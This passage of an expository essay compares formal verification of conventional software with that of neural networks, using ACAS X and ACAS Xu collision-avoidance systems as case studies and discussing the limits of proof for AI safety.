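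Ordinary programs can also be irreducible, since no tool can predict for every program whether it finishes. Programmers avoid this by writing programs they can predict, such as those whose loops have simple invariants. Training doesn't favour predictable networks, and Ball, following Wolfram, expects that training for predictability would make them less powerful. The photo classifiers in VNN-COMP fit a mild version of this claim, since training them to be verifiable lowered their accuracy.

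If ordinary programs can be both huge and irreducible, neither property is enough to distinguish neural networks from them. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) lists five common properties of deep networks and asks which are sufficient for each of two kinds of opacity.

### Whether proof can make AI safe

Some researchers hope to go further and prove that an AI system will not cause harm. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing library Hypothesis, gives three reasons to doubt this.

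First, even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds adds that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. That is too strong, because engineers can prove that a property holds by a margin larger than the rounding error.

Second, to prove that a system is safe in the world, someone must model the world mathematically and show that the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds's example is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should require proof that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know enough to specify mathematically what makes a sequence safe, let alone prove that a sequence meets the specification.

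Supporters of such proposals reply that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems or vague properties, because they can design a machine so that a narrower property is provable, for example that it never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens. The designers of seL4 succeeded in much the same way, by leaving out whatever they could not prove. A proof about the list would be feasible and worth having, but it would not cover an unlisted dangerous sequence. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the danger such narrow properties cover.

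Third, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. But he doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself, because people will still use learned systems for tasks where those systems do better than explicit programs.

### Aircraft collision avoidance as a table and as networks

Engineers have built one safety-critical system both as conventional software and as a learned system. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing, advises pilots how to avoid a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its core is a huge table of scores for each possible piece of advice, such as "do not climb", in each situation. The system gives the advice with the best score.

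A program calculated the scores from a large penalty for a near collision and a small penalty for disturbing the pilot, so no engineer chose them one at a time. The table is explicit, so anyone can look up an entry, but it is no easier to read through than a network's weights.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) examined a development version of the table called run 13. This table covers 45 relative heights, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 33 previous advisories, 101 distances, 187 relative speeds and 37 angles, which combine to give about 648 billion situations.

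The researchers used the equations of motion to prove when each piece of advice is safe, rather than trying to prove the table directly. For instance, if the system tells a pilot to climb and the intruder is below, the worst case is that the pilot climbs as slowly as the advice allows. The advice is safe if the intruder stays far enough below that path. The proof covers every position and speed, not just those in the table, but it assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot responds within a set time.

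They then compared the proved conditions with the table's advice in all 648 billion situations, which took ten computers about eight days. Because ACAS X can change its advice during an encounter, they looked for situations where later advice might not be able to correct the first, but different first advice would have been provably safe. They found between 32 million and 899 million such situations, depending on how they assumed the pilot would respond. The higher figure is 0.14% of the table. Some of these situations may not be dangerous, because the proved conditions are cautious.

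The researchers also found advice that would cause a near collision unless the system later changed it. In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. Another, 600 feet above it and 4,000 feet ahead, is descending at 25 feet per second. The horizontal gap closes at 200 feet per second, so they pass each other in 20 seconds. If neither changes course, the first aircraft climbs 660 feet and the second descends 500, so the first passes 560 feet above the second. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the first aircraft rises only about 68 feet more while the second descends 500, which leaves them about 32 feet apart. The ACAS X team had found the same problem through simulation and was already correcting it.

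Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The states of real aircraft fall between the table's entries, where the system blends nearby scores, and the researchers had not checked the blended scores.

ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. According to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), researchers compressed its two-gigabyte lookup table into 45 neural networks totaling 2.4 megabytes. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that networks of this kind performed about as well as the table in simulations. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,300 weights and constants.

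These networks became a standard test for verification tools. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists ten properties. Four are checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. The first attempts took from seconds to days per instance, and some never finished. By 2023 the contest allowed about two minutes per instance.

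One property requires the network not to rank "clear of conflict" as the worst choice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property, and that one of them does so for at least 2.35% of the inputs it covers. Violations probably lead to needless turns more often than to collisions. But a network could satisfy all ten properties and still cause a collision, because each property concerns only one piece of advice in the series that determines whether the aircraft collide.

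*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together. Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid, which in effect turned the networks back into a table. They then worked backwards from every possible near collision to see whether a normal encounter could lead to it. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight.

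Within a minute, this search usually found near collisions that also happened with the original, unrounded networks. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. Random testing was much less effective. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal height, it found no collision in which the advised aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, but Bak and Tran's method found one at 882. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the rounded system and only under narrower conditions. One proof covered an advised aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 200 and 185 feet per second.

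*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the conditions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved to check neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each network has 270 hidden units, and the pilot's previous advisory determines which network the system uses. If a network never gives advice that the conditions forbid, the earlier proof also applies to it, for encounters of any length. The researchers checked eight networks for intruders in level flight, leaving out "clear of conflict" advice. They proved two safe and found the other six unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples in each. In one case, a network advised the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, which caused a near collision six seconds later.

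The counts for the table and the networks aren't comparable, because one counts table entries and the other counts regions that each contain infinitely many situations. All these systems were prototypes. But the results show that people can verify some learned systems, not only explicit ones. Teuber and colleagues proved two networks safe for every value in the range they studied, including the values between grid points that the check of the table had missed.

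They could do this because the specification comes from physics and the networks are small. In 2024, they considered 270 hidden units to be near the limit for proofs that cover all of a network's inputs. The proofs for the networks and the table also share a weakness in how they treat the other aircraft. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, point out that earlier analyses severely restricted that aircraft's manoeuvres, which limits what those analyses guarantee in real traffic.

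### The two kinds side by side

The following table compares the two kinds of system on six criteria:

| Criterion | Conventional software | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Available specification | Possible for most tasks, though often missing | Possible for tasks such as collision avoidance, but not for recognising pedestrians or giving harmless advice |
| Separable parts | Functions and modules, which can have contracts | Units with no stated purpose; researchers have to discover any larger parts |
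| Proved share | From about 0.04% of Linux to 81% of seL4 | All inputs in a stated range for some small controllers; the close neighbours of test inputs for larger classifiers |
| Cost of the next proof | Falling quickly, and proofs of unchanged parts often survive | Can rise steeply with size, and retraining usually means starting again |
| Local repair | Often a change to a few lines | Usually retraining, which can change any answer |
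| Traceable failures | Engineers can often identify the faulty step | Engineers can replay the failure, but can seldom say which part of the network was at fault |

A difference of degree should shrink as a network gets smaller or as engineers put in more work, while a difference of kind should remain even in a tiny network.

By this test, conventional software and learned systems differ in degree, both in how much has been proved and in how much effort proof takes. A tool can verify a drone controller with 275 parameters over a whole region of states, but no tool can do this for a language model. Whether a specification can be written depends on the task, not the technology, since nobody can define a pedestrian for hand-written code either. Networks still have fewer specifications in practice because people tend to use learning for tasks they can't specify.

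Conventional software is built from separable parts, and this comes closest to making it different in kind from learned systems. A programmer who writes a function to find the largest of four numbers knows how it works from the start. When Gross and colleagues trained tiny transformers on that task, they had to study the weights to discover the method, and they still left part of the weights unexplained. Better interpretability could narrow this gap, but someone would still have to recover an explanation that a programmer normally starts with.

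Correcting one output without changing others is difficult even in the network with two hidden units that illustrated interval bounds. The network calculates y = h₁ − h₂ and outputs "stop" at the input (2, 1), where h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1. If the correct output there were "go", which requires y to be negative, changing the weight on h₂ from −1 to −3.5 would fix the error by making y equal to −0.5. But it would also change the output at (4, 2), (20, 10), and every other input where x₂ is positive and less than five-ninths of x₁. In a conventional program, one extra line could change the output only at (2, 1).

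Engineers could put that line in a program around the network, which works well for a few known errors but not for thousands. Changes to conventional software can also spread beyond their intended target, as the Apache upgrade meant for one test server did. Contracts and proofs can limit this spread in explicit code, but nothing comparable limits the effects of retraining.

If engineers have saved a network's input, weights and any random choices, they can repeat a failure as often as they like, an advantage NASA did not have when it investigated Toyota's cars. They can also inspect every number inside the network, but they usually cannot explain the failure well enough to predict which other inputs will fail for the same reason.

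Engineers can sometimes find a likely cause for a learned system's failure. In one of the collisions Bak and Tran found, the networks' advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the aircraft met. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the other aircraft, and the angle given to the networks jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft had hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. The jump comes from how engineers represented the situation to the networks, so they could look for the same fault in other encounters without explaining any weights.

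### Cheap proofs and code that nobody has read

AI-written proofs will probably widen the gap between the share of conventional software that is proved and the share of learned systems that is, at least at first. The proofs of xv6 and of entry points in 123 libraries are about conventional code, and no comparable result exists for a large network. More labour alone would not produce one, because many tasks that networks do have no specification to prove them against. AI can still help with the tasks that do have one. Claude has already written most of a leading network verifier, and AI agents might take over turning explanations of networks into proofs.

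Making proofs easier to produce could also change which tasks people give to networks. The ACAS Xu networks replaced a table mainly to save memory. If an AI could write a compact program and prove that its advice always meets conditions like those of Jeannin and colleagues, engineers would have less reason to use a network for that task, though they would still need one to recognise pedestrians.

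AI-written code may narrow the gap in understanding by making conventional software less well understood. A developer who accepts 100,000 lines from an AI without reading them is in much the same position as one person who trains a network and doesn't understand it, and perhaps nobody has what Naur called the theory of the program. By contrast, as people who reject the comparison with Linux sometimes point out, each part of the kernel had an author who knew what it was for.

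A 100,000-line program that nobody has read is still easier to investigate than a neural network. It has named functions and explicit conditions, and one person reading 200 lines an hour could finish it in 500 hours. The same time spent reading a network's weights would teach that person almost nothing. Engineers can also prove properties of unread code, because a proof doesn't depend on who wrote the program. An unread program with a strong specification that people have reviewed may be safer to rely on than an old program whose authors have left. If the unread program has only passed some tests, its owners may have to read much of it during their first serious failure.
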